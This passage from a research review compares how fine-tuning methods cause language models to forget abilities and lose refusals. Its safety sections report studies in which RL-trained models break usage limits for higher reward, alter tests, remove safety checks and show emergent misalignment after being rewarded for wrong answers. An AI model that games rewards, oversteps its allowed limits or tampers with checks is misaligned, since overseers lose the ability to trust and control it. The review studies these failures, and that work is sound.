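SFT was competitive on chemistry and tool use. Choosing the chemistry run by gain alone would have raised SFT's gain by 2.2 points and its forgetting by 7.1 points. SDFT also needed careful selection, since the same choice would have raised its forgetting by 3.2 points.

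Of the two tool-use runs mentioned earlier, the gentler one scored 1.03 points lower on tool calls but kept 9.27 points more on six earlier tests. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. On instruction-following, the gentler run scored 69.9% and the other 40.1%. A developer can easily choose the worse model when relying on a small test, and Joshi and colleagues had to use these 97 questions both to select settings and to report results.

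The bar exam results are the best evidence for on-policy training. When Joshi and colleagues allowed at most three points of forgetting, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and SDFT gained 18.5. At the settings in the table, SFT lowered the model's maths score from 72.3% to 52.9%, while SDFT lowered it to 70.0%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, SFT also gained less on the exam and caused more forgetting than SDFT.

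The small data set may explain part of this. The bar-exam set has only 1,501 examples, so two passes in batches of 16 make fewer than 200 updates, and SFT needed a high learning rate to learn much in so few. More passes at a lower rate might have helped.

SDFT's advantage did not extend consistently to safety. The original model scored 21.5% on resisting jailbreaks. After chemistry training, it scored 18.0% with SFT and 13.4% with SDFT. After bar-exam training, it scored 10.7% with SFT and 11.8% with SDFT.

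A poor learning rate harmed SDFT less than SFT, but SDFT took about 1.9 times as much compute to train. Joshi and colleagues also found a way to tune SFT by trying four settings per task instead of 21. A developer starts with small batches and a middle learning rate, then lowers the rate if forgetting exceeds two points and raises it otherwise. This method found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but its setting for the bar exam scored 2.7 points below the best on the combined measure. Three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and refusals, led to the same choices as all nine categories.

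### Why small steps help, and when they fail

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar effect. The study trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on medical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the models averaged 55.8% on the calculations and 38.1% on general tests. At 10⁻⁶, their average on the calculations was 2.4 points lower, at 53.4%, but their average on general tests was 31.1 points higher, at 69.2%.

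Their theory sets an upper limit on forgetting for a fixed improvement Δ on the new data:

$$\text{forgetting} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

λ is the size of each step in the model's probabilities, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> depend on the model and data. If both constants are 1 and Δ is 2, the limit falls from 4 at λ = 0.5 to 2.4 at λ = 0.1. However small the steps, it never falls below 2. This fits the bar-exam result, though an upper limit can't show how much a model will actually forget.

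No single learning rate is safe in every setting. Lin and colleagues saw heavy forgetting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, while Joshi and colleagues' best chemistry run used a rate six times as high. Lin and colleagues also found that models tolerated higher rates when trained to output only a label, without reasoning. They attribute this to label-only answers containing fewer unlikely tokens. In their theory, the largest safe step halves when the number of unlikely tokens quadruples.

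They therefore tried giving unlikely tokens less weight in the loss. This preserved more general ability at the higher learning rate, but it is a poor way to teach new facts, because unfamiliar names are made of unlikely tokens.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, keep the full loss and vary the learning rate during training. Their method, FINCH, sets the rate η at each step from the current training loss *L*:

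$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}}$$

With κ = 10⁻⁵, a loss of 4 gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and a loss of 0.25 gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. FINCH therefore takes small steps while the new material is unfamiliar and larger ones later. The usual schedule instead reaches its highest rate soon after training starts. The formula comes from a proof that the forgetting in one step is at most roughly proportional to η√*L*. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a more complex optimiser.

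Qwen3-4B learned facts about invented authors in one experiment and chemistry in another. Each change is the average difference from the original model's scores on four general tests, in percentage points.

| Method | New facts correct | Change in general ability | Chemistry correct | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5% | – | 29.2% | – |
| SFT, chosen for gain | 83.5% | −9.6 | 62.5% | −10.9 |
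| SFT, low rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 56.7% | +0.6 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 51.7% | −2.1 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 65.0% | −1.6 |

For the runs with a low learning rate, Prashant and colleagues chose the highest rate that kept forgetting below two points. That rate lowered the score on the new facts by 17.7 points, so Chen and colleagues were right that a low learning rate can miss the target. But FINCH reached the target with almost no forgetting while training on the same outside answers. This is strong evidence that off-policy data doesn't make forgetting inevitable.

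Across two models and three tasks, Prashant and colleagues report 93% less forgetting than with SFT. In that figure, improvements in some cases offset losses in others; counting only the losses gives 91%. They chose the runs for SFT, LoRA and the other baselines by gain, so the difference is larger than it would be against versions tuned for retention. They did not test RL or refusals of harmful requests.

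### Who writes the answers, and how many

The source of the answers used for SFT also affects its results. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. They were studying whether the benefits of maths training spread to other subjects, which is related to forgetting but not the same. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%.

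The SFT data had one correct answer for each maths problem, written either by a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or by the RL-trained model. Both versions did worse than RL on the other tasks, but the RL-trained model's answers worked better than the stronger model's. A mix of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from the stronger one did better still.

SFT had also trained on far fewer answers than RL, which samples eight per problem. Hou and colleagues raised the SFT set to about 39,000 correct answers, the number RL had produced, which closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers brought SFT level with RL, perhaps because wrong answers often contain sound steps. SFT on a mix of that size, with 90% of the answers from the RL-trained model, beat RL.

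This weakens the claim that SFT can't generalise, but it doesn't remove the need for RL, because the best answers came from a model already trained with RL. Some of the differences may also reflect answer format, since the Qwen model scored only 1.1% on MMLU-Pro after SFT on the stronger model's answers, while guessing on this multiple-choice test would score about 10%.

The comparison also depends on when SFT stops. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which face cards count as 10, then tested them with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, while accuracy under the old rule kept rising. RL after SFT recovered much of the lost accuracy but rarely raised it above the earlier peak.

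They found a similar pattern when Qwen-2.5-7B learned maths. Its average on six other tests was 55.3% at the best point in SFT, 51.1% at the end of SFT and 54.6% after RL. Its safety scores at the same three stages were 74.5%, 70.1% and 72.9%. A developer watching only the new task would have missed the best point. Stopping early will not always help, though, because Joshi and colleagues found that the most severe forgetting in their experiments began early in training.

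### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Based on these studies, poor tuning probably causes much of the reported gap, but they don't show that tuned SFT generally equals tuned RL. Joshi and colleagues compared retuned SFT with GRPO at fixed settings in four cases, and they didn't test LoRA or replay. Their criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared frontiers from many training runs and still found that RL forgot less.

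A fair test would train the same models on the same tasks with RL, LoRA, replay and plain SFT, and tune each method for retention. Chemistry, tool use and the bar exam would suit all four because they have both demonstrations and checkable answers. Each method would need its own range of learning rates, since LoRA usually needs higher rates than full fine-tuning and replay can make high rates safer. Researchers would choose settings on one set of questions, with separate limits on lost ability and lost safety, then compare gains on a separate set.

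Researchers could separate the effect of where the answers come from from the effect of step size by running SFT on outside answers and on fresh answers from the current model, using the best learning rate for each. If both runs caused equal forgetting for the same gain on the new task, large training steps would explain the original difference. If outside answers still caused more forgetting, the source of the answers would have an effect separate from step size.

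A full search with 21 settings, three seeds, four methods and three tasks would take 756 runs for each model. Joshi and colleagues' shortcut of searching only four settings per method would reduce that to 144. Their study took about 3,000 GPU-hours. RL would need more compute per run, but a well-funded laboratory could run the experiment.

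## What predicts forgetting: change in outputs, in weights or in internal circuits

Developers could more easily tune a model to keep its old abilities if they could spot damage without testing each one. Shenfeld and colleagues propose measuring how much fine-tuning has changed the model's answers on the new task. Other researchers look at changes in the weights or in circuits, which are groups of components inside the network that together do a particular job.

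The answer also affects which remedy to choose. If forgetting depends on how much the outputs change, limiting weight changes helps only by keeping the outputs close to the original ones, and a developer could limit the change in outputs directly. If forgetting depends on damage to particular circuits, constraining the direction of updates may work better because it can protect those circuits.

### A forgetting law from handwritten digits

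According to Shenfeld and colleagues, forgetting depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the original model and π the tuned one. A developer can compute this during training with no data from earlier tasks.

The researchers looked for the law in a tiny network because running RL on a language model until it stops improving is expensive. The network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It then trained on the digits alone, while the researchers measured how well it still recognised clothing. The network answered the odd-or-even question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the task had many equally good solutions.

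One SFT version taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any correct answer. The two SFT versions had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL, all the methods followed the same curve. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in the language models (R² = 0.71).

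The digit experiment also tested rival predictors.

| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old ‖ new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new ‖ old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Straight-line distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weights, by three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Internal activations, by two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

One of the weight measures used the Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. It predicted forgetting less well than KL divergence measured on the new task, even though it used data from the old task. Joshi and colleagues also found no warning sign in weight drift.

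Distance in weight space predicts forgetting poorly, partly because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Changing the weights from (2, 3) to (3, 2) moves them by 1.41 but leaves the output at six times the input. Changing only the first weight, from 2 to 2.3, is a move of just 0.3 but raises the output to 6.9 times the input.

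The table covers only the digit network. The ranking may differ in language models, and Shenfeld and colleagues' own results give some reason to suspect that it does. They compared how an SFT model and an RL model with similar accuracy on the new task represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same paragraphs remain neighbours after fine-tuning, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56. The two activation measures in the table record distance, so they could miss changes in which paragraphs are neighbours.

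### Ideal labels, and the other direction of KL

If KL governs forgetting, SFT should forget little when its training labels keep KL as low as possible. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by computing such labels for the digits. For each image, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the wrong answers and kept the correct ones in their old proportions. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution retained more than RL did. This is the best evidence for the law, because the researchers changed only the labels and correctly predicted the result. It also shows that RL is not essential for limiting forgetting, although nobody can compute such labels exactly for a language model's long answers.

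The theorem about on-policy training does not fully explain why RL does well under this law, because the theorem is about minimising KL(new ‖ old), while the law uses KL(old ‖ new). If RL makes the support assistant abandon one of two good functions, the assistant can stay close to the original model by the first measure but move far from it by the second.

The mismatch matters less in practice than in theory, because the two KL directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit experiment and give the same ideal labels. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured smaller KL shifts with RL than with SFT, so the claim that RL moves the model less does not depend on the theorem.

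### How a change of wording can cause errors elsewhere

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a shift on the new task damages old ones. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* proposes one mechanism, using a simple classifier in which the same answer can take several forms, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". SFT teaches the model its teacher's preferred form. RL rewards every correct form equally, so a model that starts with no preference among them does not develop one.

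Fine-tuning on one task can change which wordings the model prefers on another because the tasks share weights. Suppose the right answer to an old question is "no", and the model gives each wording of "no" a score of 1.2 and each wording of "yes" 1.0. SFT on another task then adds 0.5 to one wording of "yes" and 0.1 to one wording of "no". The highest-scoring "yes" is now at 1.5 and the highest-scoring "no" at 1.3, so the model gets the old question wrong even though every training answer was correct.

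The paper proves that SFT causes such errors under certain conditions and that RL avoids them. A preference for one wording also raises KL on the new task without improving accuracy, so the mechanism is consistent with the law. However, the proof covers only a linear model with two classes of answer.

### Where the law holds less well

*GFT* (2026) reports the expected order in a small maths model, with SFT showing the largest KL and the most forgetting. The results are less favourable in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, where Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on invented news articles and on biomedical documents. For two of the models, they compared KL on the training text with declines in instruction-following and maths. All four correlations were positive with the news articles, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of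 the four were negative with the biomedical documents. These results don't confirm the law, but they are only weak evidence against it. Each correlation came from just six runs, so a value below about 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

In the same experiments, fine-tuning did the most damage to instruction-following, maths and coding, the abilities that had improved most when the developers turned the base models into assistants. Across the tests, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. This suggests that the earlier improvement can help predict which abilities a model will lose, which a single KL figure for a run can't do.

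The correlation between KL and forgetting also depends on whether KL is averaged per token or per answer. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 LoRA adapters by self-distillation, varying the hints they gave the teacher. They measured KL(new ‖ old) on the new tasks. Its rank correlation with the change in old abilities was −0.19 per token and −0.48 per answer, while the law predicts a strongly negative value. One adapter had a KL of 4.10 nats per token but 20.6 per answer, because its answers averaged five tokens. Another had 0.09 nats per token but 40.4 per answer, because its answers were much longer. Old abilities changed by at most 3 points in any run, which left little forgetting to predict.

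KL also has to be measured on the finished model. *CRAFT* (2026), which merges each new task into shared components, found that forgetting fell as KL rose. But it measured KL before the merge, and the merge then kept a smaller share of the updates that had drifted furthest.

### The same drift, different damage

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide evidence for the law and for a limit on it. They used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and a Mistral model to handle harmful requests safely, then fine-tuned them on school maths. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew, across several learning rates and with or without LoRA. Helpfulness collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token. Larger models kept higher scores as KL grew.

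The researchers then changed the safety training to make its results last. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model whose reward stays high even in the worst case within a given KL distance. This amounts to maximising

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

with a penalty for drifting from the model before safety training. Here *r* is the reward, and a smaller λ puts more weight on bad answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1.0 half the time and 0.6 the other half. GRPO treats them as equally good on average. With λ = 0.2, FRPO scores the first at 0.80 and the second at about 0.71.

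Across 48 fine-tuning settings, Mistral models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety than those trained with GRPO at similar KL. FRPO also preserved maths ability better. After maths training, models from both methods scored 73.0% on a maths test. Fine-tuning on code then reduced the GRPO model's maths score to 42.3% and the best FRPO model's to 64.5%, while their coding scores were almost identical. KL measures how far a model's outputs have shifted, but how much safety or ability it loses also depends on its earlier training.

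Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried a method designed to make the model robust to small changes in its weights instead of its outputs. It preserved more safety than GRPO but less than FRPO. This result favours limiting changes in outputs, although they ran the weight-based method only at its default settings.

### More ability kept despite a larger KL

The most direct challenge to the law comes from Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained that model further with RL. The RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger.

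They looked for the explanation in attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. To find the heads that mattered, they took pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule, and blended each head's activity on the two:

$$\tilde a_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{base}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}$$

A search then looked for the smallest set of heads whose replacement (*m<sub>h</sub>* near 1) switched the model's answer to the other question's answer. In the original model, this circuit contained 297 of 576 heads. The RL model's circuit included about 68% of those 297 heads, and the SFT model's included about 52%.

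These overlaps are less striking when compared with chance. The SFT circuit contained 46% of all heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. SFT may have replaced most of the circuit, or the search may give unstable results. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would help tell these explanations apart.

The study has other weaknesses as a test of whether changes in circuits predict forgetting. It identified the circuits using chemistry, the new task, so it doesn't show whether the heads behind instruction-following or coding survived. Heads that mattered more to the original model did not change more under either method. The study also didn't test whether restoring the lost heads would bring back the old abilities.

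The KL result is also hard to interpret. Rojas Nunez and colleagues give no KL values, and they describe measuring KL on prompts from the old tests, whereas the law is based on KL measured on the new task. The RL model had also been through both stages of training, so some of its extra distance may come from the additional training.

A larger KL on old prompts does not have to mean more forgetting. *TMS* (2026) derives an upper limit on the change in a model's average score, which in its tightest form is

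$$|\Delta\text{score}| \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{old tasks}}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\Big]$$

With a KL of 0.02 nats per answer on every prompt, the score can change by at most 10 points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, which allows any score. For example, a model can reword all its answers, which raises KL a great deal, and still get them right.

### Which weights move

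Total weight change predicts forgetting poorly, but the kind of change matters. Shuttleworth and colleagues had shown that LoRA's strong new directions, or intruder dimensions, contribute to forgetting. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when they appear. If a developer multiplies a finished LoRA update by *s*, an intruder should appear in a given matrix at

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(AB)}$$

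where θ̄ is a threshold computed from the original matrix and γσ<sub>1</sub>(*AB*) is the strength of the update's main direction. If the threshold is 3 and the strength is 2, *s*\* is 1.5, so the update is still safe at its normal size. If the strength is 4, *s*\* is 0.75 and the intruder is already there.

Xie and Alanwar scaled 16 adapters up and down and recorded the strength at which each model's predictions of Wikipedia text got markedly worse. That strength had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the typical strength at which intruders appeared. When they compared updates of equal size, layers predicted to be over the intruder threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. This is strong evidence that the size of an update alone doesn't determine its damage. But intruders cause forgetting by changing outputs, so the finding is compatible with the view that output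 changes on old prompts explain forgetting.

Research on RL supports the same conclusion. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that RL tends to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, while SFT tends to change them. When they restricted RL updates to those weights, accuracy suffered and the outputs drifted further from the original model's. Which weights change can therefore affect how much the outputs change.

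### What each account predicts for the other remedies

If KL on the new task is all that matters, LoRA should forget as much as full fine-tuning at the same KL. No study here matched the two methods on KL, but one comparison from Padmanabhan and colleagues comes close. Qwen 2.5 7B trained on the news articles with LoRA scored 35.6% on the new facts, 75.9% on instruction-following and 43.5% on maths. Full fine-tuning at a reduced learning rate scored 36.3%, 76.7% and 45.2%, so LoRA gave no more protection than the lower learning rate did. If weight structure matters instead, LoRA should do better when its update is spread over more directions. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found this in three models, where a penalty encouraging such spread improved predictions of Wikipedia text at every rank from 16 upwards.

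Replay is the hardest case for the law to explain. Shi and colleagues prevented most forgetting by replaying a model's own answers to general instructions, with almost no effect on what it learned. If the model's answers on the new task moved equally far with and without replay, the law would predict equal forgetting. If forgetting instead depends on how much outputs change on old prompts, replay should reduce it, because replay trains the model on prompts of that kind. The KL loss used by Marek and colleagues penalises this change directly. KL on the new task is probably a proxy for change on old prompts, and a less reliable one when replay is used.

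Likewise, adding 300 refusals to the company's training set should barely change how the assistant calls tools, so KL on tool calls would be a poor predictor of whether its refusals survive, and KL on harmful requests would be a better one. Looking inside the model can also show where damage will spread, as it did in Bakman and colleagues' privacy experiments.

The weight-based account predicts that constraining the direction of updates will work better when it protects well-chosen weights than when it protects random ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found this in a model that learned a series of tasks with RL. Ordinary RL gave a final average of 55.9%. Penalising changes to weights selected by how much they had moved raised the average to 67.3%, while the same penalty on random weights gave 56.2%. Penalising the selected weights also kept KL on earlier tasks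 low, as an output-based account would predict. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) similarly raised accuracy on old tasks from 60.9% to 65.9% with a penalty based on curvature. Such constraints can be useful even if weight change is a poor predictor of forgetting across methods. But choosing the direction is difficult, as Ponkshe and colleagues showed for safety.

### Measurements that would decide between them

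Researchers could test the law by training some models with plain SFT and others with replay until they match in gain and KL on the new task. If the replay models still forget less, KL on the new task is not enough to predict forgetting. Measuring KL on old prompts in the same runs, in both directions and both per token and per answer, would show whether change in outputs explains the remaining difference.

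To test whether circuit damage causes forgetting, researchers would need to identify the attention heads behind an old ability before fine-tuning, and repeat the search to check that it finds the same heads. After fine-tuning, they could restore the original activity of those heads and, in a separate run, of an equal number of random heads. If the old ability returned only when the identified heads were restored, with little effect on the new task, this would be good evidence that damage to the circuit had caused the loss.

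A similar test for weights would compare updates of equal size in protected and unprotected directions. If these caused different amounts of forgetting at the same KL on old prompts, weight structure would help predict forgetting beyond what change in outputs predicts. All these tests would need to measure refusals separately. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a 5-nat rise in KL on those prompts adds only 0.005 nats to the overall average, so a developer watching that average could miss the loss of refusals.

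## Whether safety is kept by the same means as ability

Some of the evidence so far suggests that keeping a model close to its original behaviour does not always protect both its knowledge and its refusals. In the worst case, training on Guo and colleagues' 100 harmless examples removed most of a model's refusals but barely lowered its score on a science quiz. Joshi and colleagues found that after bar-exam training, SDFT had a large advantage in maths but a tiny one in resisting jailbreaks.

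Refusal is also only one part of safety. A support assistant could refuse every harmful request and still break other rules, for example by giving out an address without checking who is asking.

### RL with checkable rewards

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RL with verifiable rewards can improve a model's reasoning and leave its safety intact. Their theory treats each answer as one of a limited number of paths. A path *r* succeeds at the task with a fixed probability *g*(*r*) and is safe with a fixed probability *s*(*r*). RL with a drift penalty of strength β reweights the original paths by *w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*)/β). The average safety of the answers therefore changes by

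$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

If safety and success are statistically independent in the original model, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

Suppose a model has four equally likely ways of handling a request, two safe and two unsafe, and RL makes each successful way three times as likely as each unsuccessful one. If one safe way and one unsafe way succeed, the safe and unsafe pairs each have a total weight of 4, so half the answers are still safe. If only the two unsafe ways succeed, the safe pair has a total weight of 2 and the unsafe pair 6, so the safe share drops to a quarter.

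For cases where independence fails, Cho and colleagues derive a limit on the change:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

χ² is another measure of the distance between two distributions. In the second example the limit is 50 points and the actual drop is 25. With a very weak drift penalty, RL keeps only the successful paths. If those made up half of the original answers or fewer, the limit is 100 points or more, which rules nothing out. The experiments used penalties of 0.001 or less.

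Like the theorem in *RL's Razor*, the theory leaves out how training on some prompts changes the answers to others, such as harmful requests that never appear in training.

Cho and colleagues tested six models trained with RL and two trained with SFT, using a classifier to judge their responses to 1,418 prompts. The prompts came from five safety sets, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger, harmful questions and a broad mix of requests from BeaverTails. On average, the rate of harmful responses was 3.2 points lower in the RL models than in the models they started from, and 24.8 points higher in the SFT models.

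That average makes RL look better than it was for most of the models. The harmful-response rate fell only in the two RL models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had responded harmfully to about 60% of the prompts before training. It rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points in the other four, and the largest rise was in the only RL model with the same starting point as the SFT models.

| Model | Harmful responses, all five sets | Harmful responses, BeaverTails | Maths contest (AIME 2024) |
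|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| After RL | 13.8% | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| After SFT (OpenThinker) | 25.0% | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| After SFT (s1.1) | 44.1% | 50.3% | 53.3% |

SFT did much more damage, but the RL model had learned almost nothing. It gained the equivalent of one question out of 30 on the maths contest, while the SFT models gained 40 points or more. The RL model was also trained on different data, maths problems with checkable answers, while the SFT models imitated worked reasoning from two other collections. The method, the data or the amount learned could each explain the difference in damage.

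One of the smaller RL models is a better test of whether a model stays safe when its ability really improves. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 64.6% to 78.2% on a set of competition maths problems, and its harmful responses rose by only 2.6 points. However, it was a base model, so it had few trained refusals to lose. The results make it plausible that RL on maths does little harm to refusals, but they don't show that SFT on the same problems would do more harm for the same gain.

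### When the reward favours bad conduct

RL tends to find the closest policy that earns full reward, which protects safety only if the behaviour that earns the reward is acceptable. Suppose the support assistant is rewarded for closing tickets, and can close one kind of ticket only by skipping an identity check, which it does 20% of the time before RL. The closest policy with full reward skips the check every time. Its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats, compared with 3.0 nats in the earlier example of imitating a teacher whose answers were always correct. A model can therefore stay fairly close to its original behaviour and still become much less safe.

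Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks with this kind of conflict and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on them with GRPO. In one task, the model completed computing jobs using local computation and an outside service, and the instructions limited its use of the service. It could always finish the required work within the limit, but exceeding the limit let it do more work and earn a higher reward. The results below cover 48 attempts with the limit in force and 48 with wider permission. Work scores run from 0 to 1.

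| Training | Broke the limit | Finished without a violation | Work done under the limit | Work done with wider permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 72.9% | 0.675 | 0.834 |
| Reward for work only | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.908 | 0.999 |
| Reward for work, minus a penalty for violations | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0.689 | 0.965 |

Rewarding only the work made the model better at the job, including when it was allowed to use the service more, so a test of ability would have shown only progress. In Cho and colleagues' theory, independence fails in this case because the unsafe paths are the ones that succeed. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded exceeding the limit, the model profitably broke the rule in 97.9% of restricted attempts after 128 updates.

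The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model breaks a rule at any point in the task. It changes which policy is best only if it is larger than the extra reward the model can earn by breaking the rule. It worked well when Shen used it from the start, but only partly reversed rule-breaking in a model that had already learned it. Some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar rules. On 32 new tasks where the requirements for evidence changed midway, the model trained with the penalty finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on work alone. A program could check every rule in these tasks, which is often impossible for a real company's rules.

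In another of Shen's tasks, the model's reported scores rose while its actual software repairs declined. This is reward hacking, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls.

A bad reward can also affect behaviour far from the training task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used RL to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Training on many of these subjects led the models to give malicious or illegal suggestions in reply to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In similar SFT experiments on GPT-4o, earlier safety training made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that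 the starting model's behaviour matters more in on-policy training. If so, earlier safety training offers some protection during RL, but not enough to offset a bad reward.

They also tried a more realistic fault, in which a weak grader for programming tasks did not detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time but still scored 0% on their main misalignment evaluation. In other evaluations, it more often gave confident answers to questions that needed tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal.

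The reward may also come from a reward model, a language model trained to score answers, and fine-tuning can damage that model too. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), narrow harmful fine-tuning made Llama-based reward models prefer harmful advice in 86.0% to 97.3% of test pairs, while their scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 5.5 points. A company that used such a model for RL would be rewarding harmful advice and would see little sign of it on the general benchmark.

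### Four defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) tested whether common ways of limiting how much a model changes during SFT prevent emergent misalignment. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of about 5,400 subtly bad answers each, one of insecure code and the others of bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked the models 24 open-ended questions on other subjects, and a judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

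The KL penalty worked like the one Riemer and colleagues used, and feature matching applied the same idea to internal activations. Safe LoRA projected the finished update onto alignment directions. Interleaving added 5% harmless requests with good answers from a general instruction set.

To measure how much learning suffered, the researchers checked how well each model still learned the narrow bad behaviour. They also trained models on two harmless tasks: answering questions in Faroese, and doing arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, so that "+" might mean "multiply". The first three columns of results are averages over the four bad data sets, and the arithmetic column is an average over three versions of the altered task.

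| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject | Altered arithmetic correct | Faroese questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Feature matching | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 10.8% | 3.3% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 43.8% |
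| Interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 34.4% | 43.9% |

The KL penalty prevented the most misalignment, but the model learned only about half as much of the narrow behaviour and none of the altered arithmetic. Riemer and colleagues also found that a strong KL penalty held back learning. A weaker penalty may avoid much of this effect. On the insecure code, a penalty one-tenth as strong reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to 1.1% without reducing what the model learned about the task.

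Interleaving protected nearly as well as the KL penalty and did not reduce learning of the narrow behaviour, although after training on the security advice it raised the share of incoherent answers from 19.4% to 26.1%. Safe LoRA reduced that learning almost as much as the KL penalty did but prevented less than half of the misalignment.

Feature matching bears most directly on whether safety and ability need the same protection, because it was designed to stop models from forgetting concepts. It didn't help preserve safety here. But it also didn't slow learning, and changing its strength made almost no difference, so the penalty may have been too weak to have any effect.

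A revised version of the study shows that a KL penalty can also impair learning in RL. GRPO without a penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school maths from 66.3% to 90.7%. The score was 87.7% with a penalty of 0.1 and 61.3%, below the starting point, with a penalty of 1.0. Mixing in 5% safe data gave a score of 91.3%. The experiment measured learning, not safety.

The revised version also compared sources of safe answers for Qwen2.5-32B. The model's own (on-policy) answers and answers from the public data set protected almost equally well, with 5.1% and 5.2% of general answers misaligned. But only 1.8% of answers were incoherent after training with the on-policy data, compared with 7.4% with the public data. This fits the findings on replay, where a model's own answers also preserved its abilities better than answers from other sources.

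### Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

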